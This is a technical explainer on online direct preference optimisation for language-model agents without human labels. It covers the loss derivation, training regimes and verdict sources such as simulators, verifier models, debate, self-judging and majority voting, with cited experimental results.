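# Online direct preference optimisation for agents trained without labels

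## How DPO works and what changes when the agent makes its own pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of outputs, a better one and a worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that older method, developers first train a separate model to predict human ratings, then train the language model to produce outputs that the separate model rates highly. In the original version of DPO, people compare the outputs before training, and the comparisons stay fixed.

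In the online form for agents, the model produces both outputs of each pair itself, while it acts. The environment, a vote among the model's own attempts, or a model acting as judge determines which output is better, so no person labels anything during training. The attraction is mostly practical, since an agent's run can last dozens of steps and comparing two of them by hand is slow. The loss function stays the same, but trust in the data now depends on how reliable these automatic verdicts are, rather than on human judgement.

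Much of the evidence on online DPO comes from single-turn work, in which a model gives one answer to a mathematics problem or chat message. It is often unclear whether those results carry over to agents that act over many turns.

### Agents, policies and trajectories

The running example is a household task from *ALFWorld* (2020), which turned the tasks of an earlier visual benchmark into text games. The task, as *WALL-E 2.0* (2025) describes it, is to place a cooled lettuce on a countertop. The agent reads a short description of the room and responds with a command, such as "take lettuce 1 from countertop 1" or "cool lettuce 1 with fridge 1". The simulator then returns a description of what the agent now sees or, as *StateAct* (2024) notes, a message that the command failed. The agent never sees the whole house at once, so it has to search for the lettuce. At the end, it gets a reward of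 1 if a cooled lettuce is on a countertop and 0 otherwise.

Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, set this up formally for language-model agents. Call the instruction $u$, the actions $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ and the observations $o_1, o_2, \ldots$ One complete run is a trajectory, $e = (u, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_n)$. The model in training is the policy, $\pi$: given everything so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next action. The probability of a trajectory is the product of those probabilities:

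$$\pi(e \mid u) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \pi(a_j \mid u, a_1, o_1, \ldots, o_{j-1})$$

The product includes only the actions. Because the simulator generated the observations, Song and colleagues mask them out and add up the log-probabilities of the tokens (word fragments) the agent produced, including any reasoning before a command.

Suppose the agent tries the lettuce task twice. In one run it takes the lettuce, cools it in the fridge, puts it on a countertop and gets a reward of 1. In the other it skips the fridge and gets 0. The two runs make a preference pair, with the first as the chosen trajectory and the second as the rejected one.

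### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from the usual objective of reinforcement learning for language models. Write $x$ for a task and $y$ for an output; for the agent, $y$ is a whole trajectory. The policy should earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ without straying far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a copy of the policy from before training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

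The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default, while Song and colleagues use 0.5 for ALFWorld and 0.1 for two other simulators.

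This problem has an exact solution (Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, spells out every line of the algebra). For one task, the quantity to maximise is the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

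where the normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In these terms the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence falls to zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself.

The formula multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the output's reward. With rewards of 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, a successful run's probability increases by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, relative to a failed run's. If the reference model completes the lettuce task in 1% of its runs, the best policy completes it in about 99.6%. At $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is only 7.4, and the best policy completes the task in about 7% of its runs. If the reference model gives a run zero probability, the best policy does too, whatever the run's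 reward.

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible run. DPO gets round this by turning the formula inside out. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the policy that would be best for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\left[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The other ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that one output beats another at

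$$p(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference between the rewards counts, so when the expression for $r$ goes into this formula, $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and drops out.

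Both members of a preference pair have to come from the same task, because only then does the normalising constant drop out. If a successful lettuce run were paired with a failed run at another chore, the formula would keep the difference between two normalising constants, neither of which anyone can compute.

The rest contains only probabilities that a computer can read off the two models. Put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, and look for the weights $\theta$ that make the recorded verdicts most likely. With $y_c$ for the chosen output and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

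$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[g(y_c) - g(y_r)\right], \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $g(y)$ is an output's log-probability gain over the reference model, and $m$ is the margin: $\beta$ times the difference between the two outputs' gains. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m) \left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\right]$$

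Each training step moves against the gradient, which pushes the probability of the chosen output up and that of the rejected output down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales this push. It is close to 1 when the margin is strongly negative, meaning the policy has moved towards the rejected output, and close to 0 when the margin is large and positive. Rafailov and colleagues tested a baseline that pushes in the same directions without this weight, and on summarisation it collapsed into repeating a single word.

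The derivation fits agents a little less well than chat. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) redid it with every token as a separate action and showed that the hard-to-compute term still cancels if both runs start from the same state. But they assume that taking the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. A text game can meet that condition, but the cancellation is only approximate on a live website whose search results change from hour to hour.

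The simulator's verdicts also don't match the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes some noise, so that the better output wins often but not always. In the simulator, success always beats failure. Only an infinite margin gives a win probability of 100%, so the loss keeps pushing the two runs apart, ever more weakly, for as long as training lasts. A larger $\beta$ slows the drift from the reference model but doesn't stop it.

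### One pair in numbers

Take the two lettuce runs with $\beta = 0.1$ and some invented log-probabilities.

| | Log-probability, chosen run | Log-probability, rejected run | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −42 | −40 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| After some updates | −36 | −49 | 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.182 |

When the policy starts as a copy of its reference model, every pair starts with a margin of zero, a loss of $\log 2 = 0.693$ and a gradient weight of one half. In this example, the policy initially gives the failed run about seven times the probability of the successful one. The margin is still zero because it compares how much each run's probability has changed from the reference model, and neither has changed before the first update.

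After some updates the chosen run has gained 6 in log-probability and the rejected run has lost 9, so the margin is $0.1 \times (6 + 9) = 1.5$. The gradient weight has fallen to a little over a third of its starting value. At this $\beta$, a margin of 1.5 means that the odds of the chosen run against the rejected one have risen by a factor of $e^{15}$, about 3.3 million. Long trajectories can easily produce a change this large, since a shift of 0.05 per token over 300 tokens is enough. The margin and the loss would be the same if the chosen run had lost 5 and the rejected run had lost 20.

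The weight applies to the whole run, so every command in the failed run gets the same push downwards, including the sensible one that picked up the lettuce. If both runs begin with identical commands and observations, the terms for those commands cancel, and training acts only on the commands from the first difference onwards.

### Offline, semi-online and online training

The loss does not depend on which model wrote the two outputs. Rafailov and colleagues reused public datasets where they could, and their dialogue experiments relied on pairs written by an unidentified language model. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the policy differs from the model behind such a dataset when training starts, and that the gap widens as training changes the policy. To check that such gaps are real, they computed the probabilities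 that GPT-2 Large assigns to different summaries, and found that its own were far more probable than those written by PaLM 2-S. For an agent, the practical worry is that the dataset will contain many mistakes it never makes and too few of the ones it does make.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish offline, semi-online and online training by $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the copy of the policy that generates the outputs. In offline training the copy never refreshes ($s = \infty$), so all the pairs date from before training. In semi-online training it refreshes every $s$ updates; they tried 5, 10 and 100. In online training $s = 1$, and every batch comes from the latest weights. The reference model can either stay fixed throughout or move along with the generating copy. Each time it moves to the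 current policy, all margins return to zero.

Giving the value of $s$ avoids a disagreement over what the older term "on-policy" means. Guo and colleagues call training online only if both the outputs and the verdicts are fresh, and on-policy only if the outputs come from the current weights. By that standard, pairs from a policy a hundred updates old are off-policy. Yet *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, says that iterative DPO, which regenerates its pairs once per round, is best understood as on-policy.

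In Guo and colleagues' method, online AI feedback, the policy writes two responses to a prompt, a separate language model picks the better one, and one DPO step updates the policy. The annotating model scores each pair in both orders and its two scores are averaged, because such models tend to favour responses in a particular position. Since the policy now writes the responses, its weights affect the loss both through the probabilities in the margin and through which responses are sampled. Guo and colleagues leave the second effect out of the gradient, so each step corrects the current pair without accounting for how the update will change later pairs.

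On summaries of Reddit posts, human raters preferred online DPO to offline DPO in 64% of comparisons and offline DPO in 8%. This somewhat overstates the benefit of online training, because the offline model learned from human preferences while the online one learned from the judgments of PaLM 2-L, a much larger model than the policy. When the annotator was no larger than the policy, an automatic judge preferred the online model to the offline one only 36% of the time, though human raters gave the two about the same quality scores. The 64% figure therefore reflects both fresh pairs and a strong teacher, and an agent that judges itself has only the fresh pairs. These experiments all tested single responses in summarisation and chat.

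In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used no outside annotator. Their model, Llama 2 70B, wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times on a five-point scale. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a pair, unless they tied. DPO on 3,964 of these pairs produced a second model, which generated 6,942 pairs to train a third. The three models' win rates against GPT-4 Turbo were 9.9%, 15.4% and 20.4%, but mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. Each round collects all its pairs before training on them, so this is semi-online training with a long interval, and the tasks are again chat. A later theoretical paper, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), studies a simpler version in which the reward is just the log-probability that the current policy gives to its own output.

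Song and colleagues applied a similar cycle to agents that act over many turns. Their agent attempts every training task once, trains on the resulting pairs, and can then repeat the process. They ran two rounds each in a simulated web shop and a science simulator, and one in ALFWorld. With so few rounds, their training is close to the offline end of the scale.

### PPO and GRPO

The main alternative to DPO is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. It maximises the same objective, reward minus a KL penalty, but learns from single runs instead of pairs. A second network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect from each point in a run. PPO makes actions more likely when they turn out better than this estimate and less likely when they turn out worse. It also clips the ratio between new and old action probabilities to limit how far one batch of data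 can move the policy. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that the value function requires extra memory and computation.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no value function. The policy attempts the same task several times, and each attempt is weighted by its reward minus the group's average. If one of eight lettuce runs succeeds, it gets a weight of 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Online DPO also can't learn from a group whose attempts all score the same, and Lanchantin and colleagues skip any mathematics problem on which the sampled answers are all right or all wrong. PPO can still compute an update from a single run, because it compares the run's reward with its value function's estimate.

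DPO uses only the order of two outputs, while PPO and GRPO also use the size of the reward. DPO therefore avoids some noise. But Lanchantin and colleagues note that no theorem establishes how much expected reward rises when the DPO loss falls.

### Three meanings of "without labels"

Papers use "without labels" and similar phrases in three senses. In the mildest sense, no person compares the model's outputs. In a stricter sense, no expert demonstrates the task. In the strictest sense, training has no correct answers and no reward that anyone has good reason to trust. Published systems often remove one of these sources of supervision but keep another.

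| System | Human preferences | Expert demonstrations | Correct answers or trusted reward | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | None | Expert runs, for imitation and for pairs | Simulator's reward | Multi-turn agents |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | None collected for the pairs | None added to the starting model | Reference answers (mathematics), a trained reward model (chat) | Single-turn |
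| Guo and colleagues | None in the online loop | A fine-tuned starting model | None; another model's verdicts | Single-turn |
| Yuan and colleagues | Human rankings, to select the judge's training examples | 3,200 human-written answers | None; the model's own scores | Single-turn |

The self-rewarding model still relied on human preferences. Before it judged anything, Yuan and colleagues trained it on 1,630 examples of judging, keeping only those whose scores agreed with people's rankings of the answers. Song and colleagues' agent needs no human preferences, but it first imitates expert runs, and each of its pairs then compares one of its own runs with an expert's. They report that a version without expert runs still did well.

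A reward from the environment can contain human labels too. *WebShop* (2022) presented a simulated online shop in which a program computes the feedback, so that training would not need a constant supply of human judgements. But people wrote the shopping requests, 12,087 of them according to *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025), and the reward measures how closely a purchase matches the attributes, options and price in the request. The environment also comes with more than 1,600 human demonstrations. An agent can train there without new labels because somebody has already specified the right product. On a real shopping site, the agent would have no such specification to check its purchases against.

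## Where the verdict comes from when nobody labels

A preference pair requires a verdict on which of two outputs is better. When no person provides it, the possible sources differ mainly in how much their verdicts depend on the policy itself. A simulator that checks where the lettuce ended up gives a verdict independent of the policy, while a vote among the policy's own answers repeats any mistake that most of them share.

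Random errors in the verdict do limited damage. Suppose the verdict is right with probability $q$ and its mistakes are independent. At a margin of zero, right and wrong pairs push equally hard in opposite directions, so the average push is $2q - 1$ times what a perfect verdict would give, or 64% at $q = 0.82$. As the margin $m$ grows, wrong pairs get more weight than right ones, and the pushes balance at $m = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, about 1.5 for $q = 0.82$. Training therefore slows and stops earlier, but it still moves in the right direction. If the verdict makes the same mistake every time, nothing cancels it, and the policy learns the mistake.

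### The environment's outcome

In the simplest arrangement, a program checks the result after the agent finishes the task, as in Song and colleagues' household simulator. Nearly all the compute goes into the run, because the agent has to finish before there is a result to check.

The program checks only the conditions its author wrote. A run that opens every cupboard before finding the lettuce gets a reward of 1, and so does a direct run, so the rewards don't favour the shorter search. A run that cools the lettuce but stops one command short of putting it on the countertop gets 0, the same as a run that never finds the lettuce. If the conditions are loose, the program will also accept results that nobody wanted. These errors do stay the same as the policy changes, which makes them easier to find than the errors of a judge that changes with it.

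Many agent tasks come without such a program. *Iterative Tool Usage Exploration for Multimodal Agents via Step-wise Preference Tuning* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists eight earlier methods of collecting training data for agents. By their account, three train a reward model, one uses a pre-trained model unchanged, and four draw on expert labels or expert data. They argue that correct answers and expert runs are both scarce for questions about images and office documents, so they used a second model for the verdict.

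### A second model that checks each step

SPORT trains an agent that writes short pieces of code to call tools, such as a web search or a program that locates objects in a picture. Language models generate the tasks. At each step the agent proposes five actions and executes them all. A separate language model, Qwen2.5-7B, picks the best action based on the task, the history, the five actions and their results. Pairing that action with each of the four rejected ones gives four preference pairs, and the run continues from the chosen action. About 2,000 tasks produced 16,000 pairs.

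Because the verdict applies to single steps, even a failed run can supply useful pairs. Checking took only 3.36 of the method's 82 GPU-hours, while running the tools took almost 10 and training took 61.

To check the verifier's verdicts, Li and colleagues asked 20 AI researchers to judge 50 steps each. The researchers' preferences matched the verifier's 82% of the time. Much of this agreement may come from code errors, which are easy to see and appeared in 82% of the rejected steps and 18% of the chosen ones. A program can detect a crash without a language model, so the agreement rate is weak evidence of how well the verifier ranks steps that all run. The verifier must also pick a winner when all five actions are poor, which may explain some of the errors among the chosen steps.

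A subtler weakness is that nothing checks the final answer. The prompt covers which tool calls led to desirable results, but not whether those results are correct. A sensible search that returns a false fact can therefore rank above a clumsy search that returns a true one.

These are among the few results in this area on multi-turn agents. On GTA, a benchmark of 229 tool-use tasks that mostly take two to four steps, the share of correct answers rose from 53.9% to 60.3%, and the share of code that ran without errors rose from 84.3% to 91.9%. On GAIA, a harder benchmark with some much longer tasks, correct answers rose from 17.0% to 20.6%. Li and colleagues also tried DPO on a fixed dataset, with GPT-4o's actions as the chosen outputs and the agent's as the rejected ones, but this reached only 55.1% on GTA.

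Before SPORT training, the agent behind the headline figures learned to imitate 20,000 trajectories from a commercial model. Without that stage, SPORT raised accuracy on GTA from 42.3% to 55.1%, slightly above what imitation alone achieved. Li and colleagues report that SPORT takes a third less GPU time than the imitation stage, but the best agent used both.

### Contests between copies of the policy

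A judge who can't check an answer may still be able to tell which of two arguments is stronger. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) uses this idea to train a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Two copies of the model defend opposite answers to a question about a short story. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, sees only the passages that the debaters quote. After each copy gives two speeches, the judge assigns a probability to each answer.

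To produce preference pairs, the copy in training writes two speeches at each of its turns, and the debate continues separately from each. A speech's reward is the judge's average confidence in that copy's side over all the endings that follow from the speech. With two turns, each debate gives three pairs, one from the opening turn and one from each of the two branches. Both speeches in a pair defend the same side after the same history, so the normalising constant cancels, as DPO requires.

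Standard DPO uses only which of the two rewards is higher. Arnesen and colleagues also use the difference between them, converting the rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ into a target probability, $\sigma(7(r_1 - r_2))$, that the first speech is better. If the judge's confidence is 0.7 after one speech and 0.6 after the other, the target is 67%. The preference part of the loss is then lowest at a margin of 0.7, whereas standard DPO would keep increasing the margin indefinitely. In head-to-head debates, models trained with this loss beat those trained with standard DPO 71% of the time when the reward was the logit of the confidence, and 67% when it was the logarithm. Using the confidence itself worked slightly better than either.

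After two rounds of training, the debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates. The judge's accuracy also rose by 4 percentage points, although neither the judge nor the debaters had learned from the correct answers. In a control experiment without an opponent, a single model argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Training made this model more persuasive too, but did not make the judge more accurate. The model quoted less of the story and repeated itself more. Its success with the training judge had a correlation of only 0.51 with its success with an untrained GPT-4o judge, compared with 0.98 for the debaters.

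The judge therefore seems harder to exploit when a debater has an opponent. Rebuttal probably isn't the reason, since the judge was just as accurate when debates had only one round of speeches and neither side could reply.

A debate rewards winning, and half of the pairs come from debaters defending the wrong answer. The judge also relies on human labels, because Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned it on people's judgments of earlier debates. The method needs two opposing positions, which two lettuce runs don't provide, although two copies of the model could perhaps debate which run went better. The experiments covered only two-turn debates on reading comprehension, with no environment to act in.

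### The model as its own judge

Under the judging prompt in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding method, the model gives each answer up to five points in total for relevance, completeness, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and writes a short justification before the total. It scores each of four answers three times, so every new prompt requires twelve judgments.

Yuan and colleagues checked the scores against people's rankings of human-written answers. A model with no training in judging ordered 65.1% of the pairs as people did. Training on examples of judging raised this to 78.7%, and two rounds of DPO on the model's own pairs raised it to 80.4% and then 81.7%, without any new examples of judging. The wording of the prompt had a larger effect than any of this training. The untrained model agreed with people 26.6% of the time when a different five-point prompt described grades of quality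 instead of points to add up. Random guessing would give 50%, so ties presumably counted as disagreements.

The test may overstate how accurately the judge ranks answers during training. There, the judge has to rank four answers from the same model, which are likely to resemble one another more than answers by different people do.

One typical error of such a judge is to favour longer answers. The self-rewarding model's answers more than doubled in average length over the two DPO rounds. Another is to miss mistakes that the model would make itself. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the same rounds. Yuan and colleagues attribute weak results in mathematics to their starting prompts, which contain little mathematics. But a model that can't solve a problem will also struggle to judge which of two solutions is right.

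Later work tried to improve the judging. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the model also compares its own judgments, and DPO trains it on pairs of better and worse judgments. With an added control on length, this beat the original self-rewarding method in chat, and the model's verdicts agreed more with those of people and stronger models. The same model still ranks the judgments, though, so it can miss the same flaw both when it judges answers and when it ranks those judgments. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the model judges individual steps of mathematical reasoning. That is closer to what an agent would need, but the steps are lines of a solution, and no environment responds to them.

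A calculation shows what happens when a model's judgment contains nothing beyond its existing preferences. The log-probability reward in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* is such a case, with the current policy $\pi_t$ also serving as the reference model. Put this reward into the formula for the best policy from the previous section:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta} = \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

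With $\beta = 1$, each round squares every probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Two answers that start at 60% and 40% move to 69% and 31%, then 84% and 16%, then 96% and 4%. The answer that starts out more likely becomes more likely each round, whether or not it is correct. If the model usually gives the right answer to begin with, this improves it, because it ends up giving that answer nearly every time.

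### DPO's implicit reward as judge

A model trained with DPO can also be used to score outputs. After a round of training, $\beta$ times an output's log-probability gain over the reference model estimates its reward. This estimate is usually called the implicit reward. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents DICE, a method that uses it to label the next round of pairs.

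The method starts with a chat model already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that it treats as a record of human preferences. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt. Each response's reward is its log-probability under the current policy minus its log-probability under the previous one, which in effect measures how strongly the last round of training favoured that kind of response. The responses with the highest and lowest rewards become a pair. Scoring this way takes much less compute than writing a judgment, because it requires no new text.

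Any bias that the last round instilled therefore carries over into the new pairs. On average, chosen responses were 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. Chen and colleagues penalise each character at a rate that brings the average length difference close to zero. They also replay old data, drawing half of each round's training pairs from the original dataset so that the policy doesn't forget what it learned there.

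| Length penalty | Replay of original pairs | Win rate after one round |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 13.3% |
| No | Half of the pairs | 15.9% |
| Yes | No | 18.9% |
| Yes | Half of the pairs | 19.0% |

These are length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo for a model that started at 12.7%. The length penalty accounts for nearly all of the first round's gain. Replay adds almost nothing once the penalty is in place, though Chen and colleagues found that an even mixture was best over two rounds, reaching a win rate of 20.7%. Doubling the penalty made the model worse by teaching it to write answers that were too short.

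On 500 pairs of the model's own responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a conventional reward model trained on the same preferences and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 pairs. So the implicit reward seems relatively good at ranking the outputs of the model it came from. It still depends on a sound first round, and Chen and colleagues warn that a badly trained implicit reward can make the process collapse. They saw no further improvement after three rounds. These results all come from single-turn chat, and the method still uses labels, since half its pairs come from a labelled dataset.

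### Two ways for a majority vote to be wrong

Voting needs no judge. The policy attempts a question many times, a program extracts the final answers, and the most common one becomes a pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct. Attempts that reach this answer are used as chosen outputs and the rest as rejected outputs. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this procedure for online DPO and tests it on single-turn questions in mathematics and science.

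For agents, voting makes sense only if the run ends in something a program can compare, such as a price found on a website. A run of the lettuce task ends with a kitchen in some state, and an agent that forgot the fridge may report success as confidently as one that didn't. The number of actions also grows quickly. With 32 attempts per task, a 30-step task takes 960 actions to produce one verdict.

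The analysis assumes that a question has only two possible answers. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a single attempt is right. If the policy could make unlimited attempts, the answer with more than half of them would always win. This is the population majority, and it is right when $\rho > 1/2$ and wrong when $\rho < 1/2$. With only $k$ attempts, the winner may differ from the population majority by chance. Set $B = 1$ if the population majority is wrong and $B = 0$ if it is right, and let $V$ be the probability that the sampled winner differs from it. The probability that the vote is wrong is then

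$$U = B + (1 - 2B)\,V$$

This equals $V$ when the population majority is right, so only an unlucky sample can produce a wrong answer. It equals $1 - V$ when the population majority is wrong, and then only an unusual sample can produce the right answer.

To bound $V$, take the case $\rho > 1/2$. For the vote to go wrong, the share of right attempts has to fall from its expected value $\rho$ to one half or less. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the probability of this, and the case $\rho < 1/2$ works the same way:

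$$V \le \exp\left(-2k\left(\rho - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right)$$

With 33 attempts and $\rho = 0.7$, the exponent is $-2 \times 33 \times 0.2^2 = -2.64$, so the vote is wrong at most 7% of the time. With $\rho = 0.3$, the exponent is the same but the population majority is wrong, so the vote is wrong at least 93% of the time. The exact probabilities show that the bound is loose.

| Chance that one attempt is right | One attempt wrong | Vote of 33 wrong: bound | Vote of 33 wrong: exact | Vote of 101 wrong: bound |
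|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30% | at most 7% | 0.8% | at most 0.03% |
| 0.55 | 45% | at most 85% | 28% | at most 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | at least 93% | 99.2% | at least 99.97% |

In the last row, voting raises the error rate from 70% for a single attempt to almost 100% for a vote of 33. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the policy's most common answer, which here is wrong. Taking more than 33 attempts helps in the middle row, where the policy favours the right answer only slightly and a vote of 33 often fails to pick it.

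Let $\alpha$ be the share of questions on which the population majority is wrong, and suppose that $\rho$ is at least $\gamma$ away from one half on every question. The average error of the vote then lies within $e^{-2k\gamma^2}$ of $\alpha$. Wang and colleagues extend this result to the trained policy, whose true loss is at most the sum of its loss on the pseudo-labelled pairs, $\alpha$, $e^{-2k\gamma^2}$, and a term that shrinks as the number of pairs grows. More attempts reduce the exponential term and more pairs reduce the last term, but neither reduces $\alpha$.

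We also can't tell from the votes which questions belong to $\alpha$. A question with $\rho = 0.9$ and one with $\rho = 0.1$ both produce about 90% agreement, so we need outside information to tell them apart.

Real questions often have more than two possible answers, which usually helps. If 30% of attempts are right and no wrong answer gets more than 10%, the right answer will normally win the vote. The two-answer analysis fits best when most failed attempts make the same mistake, such as misreading the question in the same way.

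### Softening doubtful votes

Since a wrong population majority is out of reach, Wang and colleagues designed their method to limit the damage from sampling variation. They call it prompt-conditional distributionally robust DPO, or PC-Dr.DPO. The policy makes 32 attempts at each question, and a program forms eight pairs from them at random. Let $\kappa$ be the share of attempts that agree with the pseudo-label, and $m_i$ the margin of pair $i$. The loss on the question is

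$$\mathcal{L} = -T \log\left(\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \sigma(m_i)^{1/T}\right), \qquad T = 2\kappa$$

In the gradient, each pair now gets an extra weight proportional to $\sigma(m_i)^{1/T}$. This weight is larger for pairs that the policy already orders the way the vote does, and the difference is greater when $\kappa$ is small. Such pairs have large margins, so DPO's own factor $\sigma(-m_i)$ makes their contribution small. A divided vote should therefore lead to a smaller update than a clear one.

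The effect is small. Two pairs with $\sigma(m) = 0.6$ and $0.4$ get weights of 0.56 and 0.44 at a vote share of 0.9, and 0.66 and 0.34 at a vote share of 0.3. The average push falls from 0.489 to 0.467, about 4%. The reference model is also the policy from just before the update, so every margin starts at zero, and the first gradient step weights all the pairs of a question equally, however divided the vote was.

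PC-Dr.DPO also replaces plain vote counting. From the second update on, a program gives each attempt an implicit reward by comparing its log-probability under the last two versions of the policy, much as in DICE. The program adds up the rewards for each answer, and the answer with the highest total becomes the pseudo-label. The theory covers ordinary majority votes, so it doesn't strictly apply to this rule.

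The last component is a cache. When all 32 attempts at a question agree, there is no rejected output to form a pair with, so the method stores the attempts instead. If a later vote on the same question produces a different answer, the method discards the new pairs and trains the policy to reproduce the stored attempts. This protects the policy from forgetting answers it once gave unanimously, but it also preserves wrong answers, since all 32 attempts can agree on one.

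### What voting achieved in practice

Wang and colleagues tested five small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on six benchmarks. They compared PC-Dr.DPO with three other methods that learn without answers: RENT, which rewards confidence; TTRL, which uses the majority vote as a reward for reinforcement learning; and Co-Reward, which rewards agreement across different versions of a question. PC-Dr.DPO was best or tied for best in 24 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. It won 18 of these outright and shared first place in four. The other two counted as ties only because every method collapsed, including PC-Dr.DPO.

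The scores below are the average accuracy of 32 attempts, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-1.5B, before training | Qwen2.5-1.5B, TTRL | Qwen2.5-1.5B, PC-Dr.DPO | Qwen2.5-7B, before training | Qwen2.5-7B, TTRL | Qwen2.5-7B, PC-Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 12.2 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.8 | collapsed | collapsed | 6.1 | 17.4 | 13.3 |
| AMC | 22.0 | 33.6 | 32.3 | 43.1 | 52.7 | 53.0 |
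| MATH500 | 50.7 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 74.0 | 79.5 | 80.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 24.1 | 23.5 | 28.8 | 34.3 | 36.9 | 35.8 |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 39.5 | 10.9 | 45.3 | 72.4 | 76.1 | 77.2 |

Where both methods worked, the gap between them is often about a point. PC-Dr.DPO's clearer advantage is that it failed less badly. On MMLU-Pro mathematics, TTRL cut the smallest model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%, while PC-Dr.DPO raised it to 45.3%. RENT collapsed in 11 of the 30 combinations, TTRL and Co-Reward in three each, and PC-Dr.DPO in two. Wang and colleagues scored the final checkpoint of each run rather than the best one, which is fair because a user without labelled answers can't tell when to stop training.

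Removing the components one at a time shows how much each adds. The first two tests used Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 34.3% on AMC and 63.5% on MATH500 before training. The full method reached 45.8% and 73.3%. With a constant $T$ in place of the vote share, it reached 42.0% and 72.3%, and with plain vote counting, 44.6% and 71.4%. Most of the improvement therefore remained when either refinement alone was removed. The cache was tested on Llama-3.2-3B, where removing it lowered the MATH500 score from 58.4% to 56.3%.

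All these models trained on the test questions, without the answers. On AIME, that meant 240 passes over the same 30 questions. The scores therefore measure how much a model can improve on questions it has trained on, not how well it would do on new ones.

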